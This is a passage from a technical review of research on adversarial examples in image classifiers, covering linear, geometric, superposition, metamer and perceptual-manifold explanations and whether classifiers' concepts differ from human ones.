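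Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel's value by a quarter of its range, the error rate rose to 99%. They expected deep networks to behave similarly, because designers make training easier by choosing components that respond almost linearly. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of their one-step adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced this error rate to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The linear account predicts this difference, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

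Real networks are only roughly linear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear rule until the input crosses an internal threshold, then switch to another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every switch along a straight line between two images. If the linear account were exactly right, a photograph and its adversarial version would fall under the same rule. They fell under different rules, and there were more switches in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation, but it rules out only the strict version of the account. A score can still climb steadily through many switches if its slope changes only slightly at each one.

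The total in the formula grows with $n$ only if the weights stay the same size, so vulnerability does not follow from the number of pixels alone. Suppose someone doubles an image's resolution by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block. The classifier can now compute the same score with weights a quarter as large, so the attacker can change four times as many values but can't shift the score any further than before.

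More importantly for the question of concepts, the linear account takes the weights as given. In the test with 3s and 7s, the most damaging perturbation is the pattern of the weights' signs, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person could not readily tell that this pattern is related to 3s and 7s. A classifier whose weights formed a clear template of each digit would still be linear, but attacking it would amount to drawing a faint 7 over the 3. The linear account therefore explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people ignore. Non-robust features are still a possible explanation for that.

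### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness, the mistakes that classifiers make on grainy images. Take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and call the set of all images it gets wrong its error region. Suppose that the edge of this region is flat near the photograph, so that the region is everything on the far side of a plane (a half-space). Now add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the image across it. That part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, however many pixels the image has. So if a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies lands in the error region, the distance from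 the photograph to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a share $\mu$ of the standard normal distribution lies. For $\mu$ = 1%, it is about −2.33.

A classifier that errs on 1% of copies at a noise level of 0.1 therefore has an error about 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. Moving the photograph 39 units in a random direction leaves the answer correct 99 times out of 100, but moving it 0.23 in the right direction is enough to change the answer. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that networks tolerate heavy noise but fail under a much smaller calculated change.

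The edge of a real network's error region is not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. In one example, they added noise at a level of 0.08 to copies of a panda photograph, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong category found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri".

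For noisy images, unlike clean ones, the argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error region's boundary. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By this theorem, among all regions that contain a given share of a bell-shaped cloud of points, a half-space stays furthest from the rest of the cloud. At least half of the noisy copies of an image must therefore lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu$ is the error rate on the noisy copies. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so they could not become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer mistakes on them. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped mainly by reducing those mistakes, while several published defences that merely hid the gradient did not reduce them. An adversarially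 trained MNIST network was an exception to the general pattern, because it resisted small changes to clean digits without doing any better on noisy ones.

Ford and colleagues apply the theorem only to models, but it holds for any fixed rule that assigns labels to images, and a person's judgements could be such a rule. People also misread photographs when the noise is heavy enough. Suppose someone misreads 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph at a noise level of 0.5. At least half of all the noisy copies then lie within a distance of about 1.16 of an image the person would misread. Spread over the image's 150,528 values, that is a typical change of 0.003 per value, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. (This ignores that pixel values cannot go below black or above white.) So errors close to ordinary inputs are not enough to show that a classifier's concepts differ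 from ours.

The parallel with people is looser than this calculation suggests, because people do not always give the same answer to the same image. If the 1% of errors are lapses of attention that could happen on any image, no particular image reliably misleads the person, and there is no error region for the theorem to apply to. The theorem also does not establish how far a clean photograph is from an error. The distance in the calculation is proportional to the noise level, so someone who tolerates ten times as much noise at the same error rate can have errors ten times further away. Ford and colleagues point out that classifiers do much worse than people on noisy images, so on this account both may have nearby errors, but people's are further away.

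### Spheres and cubes

Another group of results concerns inputs without added noise. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task whose correct rule they knew exactly. They drew points from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

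The explanation is a property of spheres with many dimensions. Nearly all of such a sphere's surface lies close to any equator one cares to draw. Even if an error region covers only 1% of the surface and sits as compactly as possible around one pole, it has to reach almost to the equator, which puts it close to most of the sphere. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

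$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires an error rate of roughly 1 in 600,000.

The theorem gives the distance to the nearest error but not the reason why a classifier makes errors at all. Here a second, simpler network is more informative, because Gilmer and colleagues could write out its whole rule. It labels a point "inner" if

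$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers that the network learns. The rule is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, yet 325 of its 500 numbers were outside that range. A typical point has a little of its length in every direction, so the wrong numbers average out. An attacker can shift the point's length into the directions where the numbers are worst.

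This network had learned the wrong concept. It represented the inner sphere as an ellipsoid, too long in some directions and too short in others, and ordinary testing could not detect the difference. The high dimension did not make adversarial examples unavoidable. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on an unlimited supply of fresh points, it learned all 500 numbers correctly and had no adversarial examples. When they started a network from a perfect solution and continued to train it on a limited set, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss and can do so even while making the worst case worse. In this example, the geometry explains how a wrong concept can go unnoticed, which supports the idea that adversarial examples reveal wrong concepts.

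The theorem does not carry over directly to real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from the digits overall. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate made necessary.

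Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar limit for the cube of all possible images. They consider any classifier that assigns no more than half of the cube to a category. Let $U$ be the density of the category's images at the point where they are most crowded, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. An image from the category is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

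$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The exponent includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). If images of cats were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and more than 99% of them would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently.

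The limit applies to every way of dividing up the cube, including a person's. Since people do not generally stop seeing a cat when someone changes a photograph by that much, photographs of cats must be far from evenly spread across the cube. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula gives a probability above zero only if $U$ is less than about 7. Photographs are much more concentrated than that, because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, while most points in the cube look like static.

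Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how crowded the images in each category are, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and computer-generated pictures. They drew the smallest box that held all the sample images in a category. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a typical box filled about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube, and the share shrank further at higher resolutions. With figures like these, the formula gives a probability far below zero, so it predicts nothing about such images.

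Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block does not change the limit on robustness, except that a larger image allows longer perturbations. They also compared networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. They suggest that the variety of images within a category matters more. They also call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the size of perturbation allowed and how distance is measured.

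*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. In many dimensions, most points in a region lie near its edge, but a category's natural images may be a tiny fraction of the points a network assigns to that category. If those images all lie far from the edge, concentration of measure doesn't explain why an attacker can move them across it so easily.

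Other researchers have estimated how much concentration could contribute to the vulnerability of real classifiers. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a method that uses sample images and concluded that concentration is not the only cause. With a more accurate version of the method, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that an ideal CIFAR-10 classifier could have a robust accuracy above 93.7% at a budget of 8/255. The published robust models mentioned earlier reach 64% at most. Nobody knows whether training could produce the ideal classifier, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a proper limit must also account for the labels. Still, concentration seems to explain only a small part of the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep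 learning theory, likewise treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Even so, image size matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks generally needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. For one network that used the image model CLIP to recognise seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of ten. The researchers leave open whether the distribution of the images or the design of the networks explains this.

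### Features that share dimensions

None of these results depends on how a network represents what it sees. Researchers who study the inside of networks often describe the activity $h$ of a layer as a sum of features, such as fur or a wheel, each with its own direction $v_i$ and its own strength $a_i$. To find out how strongly feature $j$ is present, a later part of the network measures how far the activity extends in the direction $v_j$. If the directions all have a length of 1, the reading is

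$$v_j^{T}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{T}v_i)$$

The first term is the correct strength. The second is interference from other features, and it vanishes only if their directions are perpendicular to $v_j$. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents 100 features there must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The interference usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any given image and the network can learn to ignore weak readings.

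An attacker can make the interference between features add up, just as small pixel changes add up in the linear account. If 100 directions are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2, positively or negatively. One fully active feature therefore changes the reading of an absent one by only about 0.2. But an attacker can change each of the other 99 features by just 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the absent feature and lowering those that overlap negatively. The reading then rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, as if the absent feature were fully present. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.1.

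This is the best candidate so far for an explanation that doesn't require the network's concepts to differ from human ones. All 100 features could be ones that a person would recognise and use to identify a cat. The network would make mistakes only because it stores them too close together.

### Superposition in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature appeared from always to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the 20 units and became more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement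 of the features matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training networks adversarially, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The first experiment is harder to interpret because making features rarer changes the data as well as the superposition. They argue that rarer features should, if anything, make an attack harder, which would hide the effect rather than create it.

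Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each category, and the correct answer is the category with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct answer after every attack, with no need to copy the original label. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions using a matrix $W_e$, then computes a score for each category $c$ by measuring the compressed input along a direction $w_c$. The best way to turn category $j$ into category $k$ is to change the input in proportion to

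$$W_e^{T}(w_k-w_j)$$

If the categories' directions overlap, this changes the evidence for unrelated categories too.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0. The close match is unsurprising, because for a linear network the formula follows from simple algebra and an attack that follows the gradient should come close to it. Removing the compression gave stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. A perturbation could still change the network's answer, but only by changing the correct answer too. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell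 steadily as they added categories.

In the toy task, attacks transferred more often between networks that arranged the categories similarly. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged the categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of categories tended to appear together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the categories in a ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Transfer requires only the overlaps between the directions to match across networks, not the directions themselves.

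This gives another explanation for transfer, besides the possibility that networks find the same faint patterns in photographs. Similar data could lead networks to store features in similar ways and so share a weakness. This explanation fits less easily with the finding that a network trained on perturbed photographs of cats labelled "deer" recognises real deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, but they did not test this.

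The two ideas may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stood in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels, adversarially trained networks dropped the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones, even at the two levels where ordinary networks kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained networks had less superposition.

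However, the setup makes this result rather likely. The attack's budget was about 1, a tenth of the average length of the inputs, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any weak feature several times over. The networks also only had to reconstruct their inputs, so the weak features did not predict a label as non-robust features do. Still, the result suggests another explanation for the link between robustness and superposition. If adversarial training works by discarding fragile features, superposition may fall as a side effect without having caused the vulnerability.

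### Superposition in real networks

That possibility matters for the evidence from larger networks, where nobody can yet adjust superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. Activity in the more robust versions was easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training may well have caused this change. But the measurement is indirect, and activity might also be easier to rebuild in a network that had only discarded its fragile features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the experiment does not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust.

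In the last stage of the network, an ordinary photograph activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and one altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. One would expect this increase if attacks work by making many small contributions add up. But photographs altered by one-step attacks activated only 128, so the increase is not a general property of adversarial examples.

Superposition predicts that an attack will also change the scores of unrelated categories. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. When they altered a photograph of a truck until the network labelled it a car, for example, the score for "ship" also rose and the score for "horse" fell. They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between the categories' directions and compared the predictions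 with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In the 10-dimensional case, the overlaps explained less than 3% of the variation in the side effects. However, the network with 2 dimensions classified only 58.7% of images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with 10.

A layer can be wide and still use few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. As they raised the penalty, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the layer's activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the side effects of an attack and do not measure how small a perturbation can succeed. They also cover only the final layer, where the researchers know which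 direction belongs to which category. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but is not necessary, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

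## Images that a model and a person group differently

Most attacks start from a photograph and change it slightly. The mathematical accounts allow a classifier to fail on such images and still agree with people on almost all others. To find out how far its categories match human ones, researchers also have to examine images that nobody would photograph. Some use an optimiser to build images that a model assigns to a category. Others hold the model's response fixed and let everything else about an image change. They can then check whether a person would group the same images together.

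### Fooling images

A year after Szegedy and colleagues showed that an invisible change can mislead a network, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images with no recognisable object that networks labelled with near certainty (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). They bred these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which stored the highest-scoring image for each category. The algorithm repeatedly picked a stored image at random, altered it slightly and ran it through the network. If the new image beat the stored one in any category, it replaced it. In one version, every pixel could change independently, so the images looked like static. In the other, a small program computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave symmetrical, repetitive patterns.

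With a digit classifier, both the static and the patterned images reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet categories was 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs. The effect did not depend on evolution, since following the gradient also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

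A person who knows a patterned image's label can often find features of the labeled object in it. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat such a feature, and the network's confidence often fell slightly when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies. They concluded that the networks rely more on an object's parts and textures than on their overall arrangement. Several networks responded to some of the same features. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved using the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

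Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier learns to separate the categories from one another, and so divides the whole space of images among them. The region it assigns to "starfish" can then be far larger than the region that contains photographs of starfish, and an image deep inside the larger region can get a high score even if it looks nothing like a starfish.

Part of the effect also comes from AlexNet having to divide its confidence among 1,000 categories, with no option for "none of these". A high score for "starfish" therefore means only that the other 999 categories fit much worse. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding an extra category for fooling images. This didn't help with digits, where they could still evolve new images that scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. With ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But users of a website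 had evolved 70 recognisable pictures with the same kind of program, and the retrained network put 45 of those into the fooling category too. It had learned to detect the program's style, which is easier than learning that an image contains no object.

### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different physical spectra that look identical because they stimulate the eye's three types of colour receptor equally. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that differs physically from a given natural input but produces nearly the same internal activity in a model. If the model is insensitive to the same differences as people are, a person should be able to recognise its metamers.

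To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph produced at a chosen stage of the network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image by gradient descent until it produced the same activity. (Ilyas and colleagues used much the same calculation to filter their training images, but started from other photographs instead of noise.) Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so once the activity matches at one stage, it matches at every later one, including the final answer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than the activities of two random photographs match each other, and if the model gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

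Groups of about 20 people then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photograph, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like static. This happened with all ten image classifiers in the main comparison, five of which were trained on especially large datasets. People's wrong answers for late-stage metamers had no detectable pattern, so these do not seem to have resembled some other object. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result when people picked the spoken word from 793 options.

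Late-stage metamers were just as hard for people to recognise when networks were trained without labels, or on images with textures altered to make the networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise those from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the image models, other networks mostly recognised the same metamers as people did. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, so its mismatch with people is partly a mismatch with other networks as well.

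This result seems to conflict with the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, but both may occur because networks share many of the cues they use and differ in the information they leave unused. At the usual budgets, an ordinary attack mostly works through patterns that many networks share. A metamer only has to match a natural image in one network's responses, so noise remains wherever the image could carry information that network does not use. A second network that uses some of that information receives only noise in its place.

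People might also have private blind spots of this kind. Nobody can check by the same method, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues argue against the possibility. They point out that several changes to training or design made a network's metamers more recognisable to other networks, so a system can recognise objects without having so many blind spots of its own. This is a reason to doubt that human vision has as many, but it could still have some.

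### Real changes that a model ignores

A late-stage metamer looks like nothing recognizable to a person. A worse case would be an image that turned into a clear picture of something else without changing the model's response. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, and found a way to calculate them exactly.

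They built a network $F$ that loses no information. Its output contains as many numbers as the image, so one can run it backwards and recover the image. A fixed set of 1,000 of these numbers, $z_s$, serves as the scores for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers $\tilde z_n$ from another, then ran the network backwards:

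$$x^{*}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$$

The new image looked much like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 categories. The network had an ordinary ImageNet error rate of 29.5%. A search by gradient descent produced similar images for a standard ResNet-152.

People harmlessly discard information when they call both a poodle and a greyhound "dog", but these networks discard information that distinguishes one category from another. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one ignored, the second performed better. They blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but does not reward it for using the rest. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed its label. Their network learned the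 training set perfectly but got 57.1% of the test digits wrong when the pixel was missing. With a modified loss that penalises the network if the ignored numbers still predict the label, the error rate fell to 34.7%.

If there is no limit on the size of a change, ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples can be the same images. Suppose an image looks like a dog, but the model gives it the scores of a cat. If the image was made by altering a photograph of a dog, the model is too sensitive, because its answer changed even though the image still looks like a dog. If it was made from a photograph of a cat, the model is not sensitive enough, because its answer stayed the same when the image came to look like a dog. The distinction matters when the size of the change is limited by a perturbation budget, because defences are meant to keep the model's answer the same within that budget.

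Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that promise on MNIST, where networks can withstand large changes. For each image, their program searched the training set for a different digit that nearly coincided with it after a small shift or rotation, then altered the image towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. They showed the results to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the program succeeded with 37% of images and the researcher with 88%. A version that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded with 55%, typically changing about 25 of the 784.

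On the successful images, defended networks agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. When few pixels were changed, the undefended network gave the new human label 80% of the time, while five defended networks gave it between 27% and 58% of the time. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the undefended network gave it 51% of the time and the defended networks 8% to 27%, although not all of the defences were designed for changes of that kind and size.

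Another network had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that limit, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it defines a correct answer as one that matches the original digit's label, even when people no longer see that digit.

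Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to how researchers measure distance. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a change of size 19 in L2 distance, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A network that keeps its label under every change of size 19 must therefore call the pineapple a goldfinch, and a network that keeps its label only under smaller changes may still fail on invisible, noise-like ones. More generally, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that really alters the category of $x$. If some larger change leaves the category as it was, no single limit on the size of changes the network must ignore prevents both errors, because a limit below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can still let the larger change alter the label, and a limit above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ makes the network keep its label even when the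 category changes.

A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying images correctly. A perfect measure would place every image of a cat closer to every other image of a cat than to an image of anything else, so anyone who had it could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

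Their explanation for why a network can learn to be too insensitive complements the account by Ilyas and colleagues. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even after large perturbations, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Robust training can therefore teach a network to rely on cues that people don't use, just as ordinary training can. Training on shifted and rotated digits made this cue less useful and brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

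The changes allowed in these experiments are far larger than the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, at which it is safer to give the changed image the original's label. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. A small limit protects only partly, however, because the insensitivity extends beyond the distance for which a network was trained. Even MNIST networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on images that differed by 0.3 or 0.4.

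### Perceptual manifolds

These examples show that a model's category includes images it should not, without showing how many. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the extent of the whole category. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category $c$ as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D \mid p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

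Here $D$ is the number of values in the image, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the category, and $p_0$ is a threshold, set at 0.9 for CIFAR-10. To sample this set, they started with an image of random values and followed the gradient to raise $\ln p(c\mid x)$ until the probability passed the threshold. The only constraint was that every value stay between 0 and 1. They collected up to a million samples per category.

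They then calculated how many dimensions the samples spread into. The covariance matrix of the samples has $D$ eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, each of which gives the variance in one of $D$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio combines them:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_{j}\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 50 if the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one direction. For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the same ratio for ordinary photographs of each category.

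| Model | Values in an image | Dimensions of the model's samples | Dimensions of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

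A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave lower estimates but still a large gap. It gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of categories, so Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as belonging to a caption if CLIP's similarity score for the two was at least 0.6. As a control, they used the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples for this gibberish had as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise. The high dimension therefore reflects how CLIP responds to images in general and is weak evidence about its concept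 of a bedroom. The threshold is also oddly high. A photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 with a simple caption, and noise scores about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes most of the photographs that CLIP classifies correctly.

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues calculate how far a random image is from a simplified category, shaped like a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point. The expected squared distance is approximately

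$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ of the dimensions, so nothing there shortens the distance, and these contribute the first term. Within the other $d$ dimensions, the random image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of that. With radii chosen to resemble those of a real network's category, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. If a category fills almost every dimension, then, no image can be very far from it.

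Salvatore and colleagues consider this the origin of adversarial examples and a warning for efforts to align AI with human values. If they are right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have categories of lower dimension, and random images should be further from those categories. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found clear correlations in the expected direction, as they did in a smaller group of ImageNet networks. Even for robust networks, most samples still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the categories with the fewest dimensions. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the horse, dog and deer categories had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and people could recognise some of the samples from them.

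### What the dimensions measure

High dimension alone does not bring a category close enough for an attack to succeed, because the category's size also matters, and the participation ratio measures only shape. A tiny ball in the middle of the cube of images has all 3,072 dimensions but contains almost none of the cube. The ellipsoid formula depends on the radii as well as the dimension, and even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is a distance of about 7 from a typical random image, four times the longest change that the usual budget allows.

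The sampling method raises a further difficulty because each search begins at a random image and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance travelled is close to zero for the least robust networks, so the samples are almost the same as the starting noise. A million images of uniform noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063 (slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite), nearly identical to the ordinary network's 3,060. For images of ImageNet size, the noise alone would give about 131,000.

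The figure of 3,060 still shows that nearly every random image is a tiny change away from one the network confidently classifies as a cat. But this is the same vulnerability that attacks on photographs had already revealed, measured here in random noise. It also makes the correlation with robust accuracy less surprising, because the search has to change the image more when the network is more robust, and larger changes leave less of the original noise in the sample.

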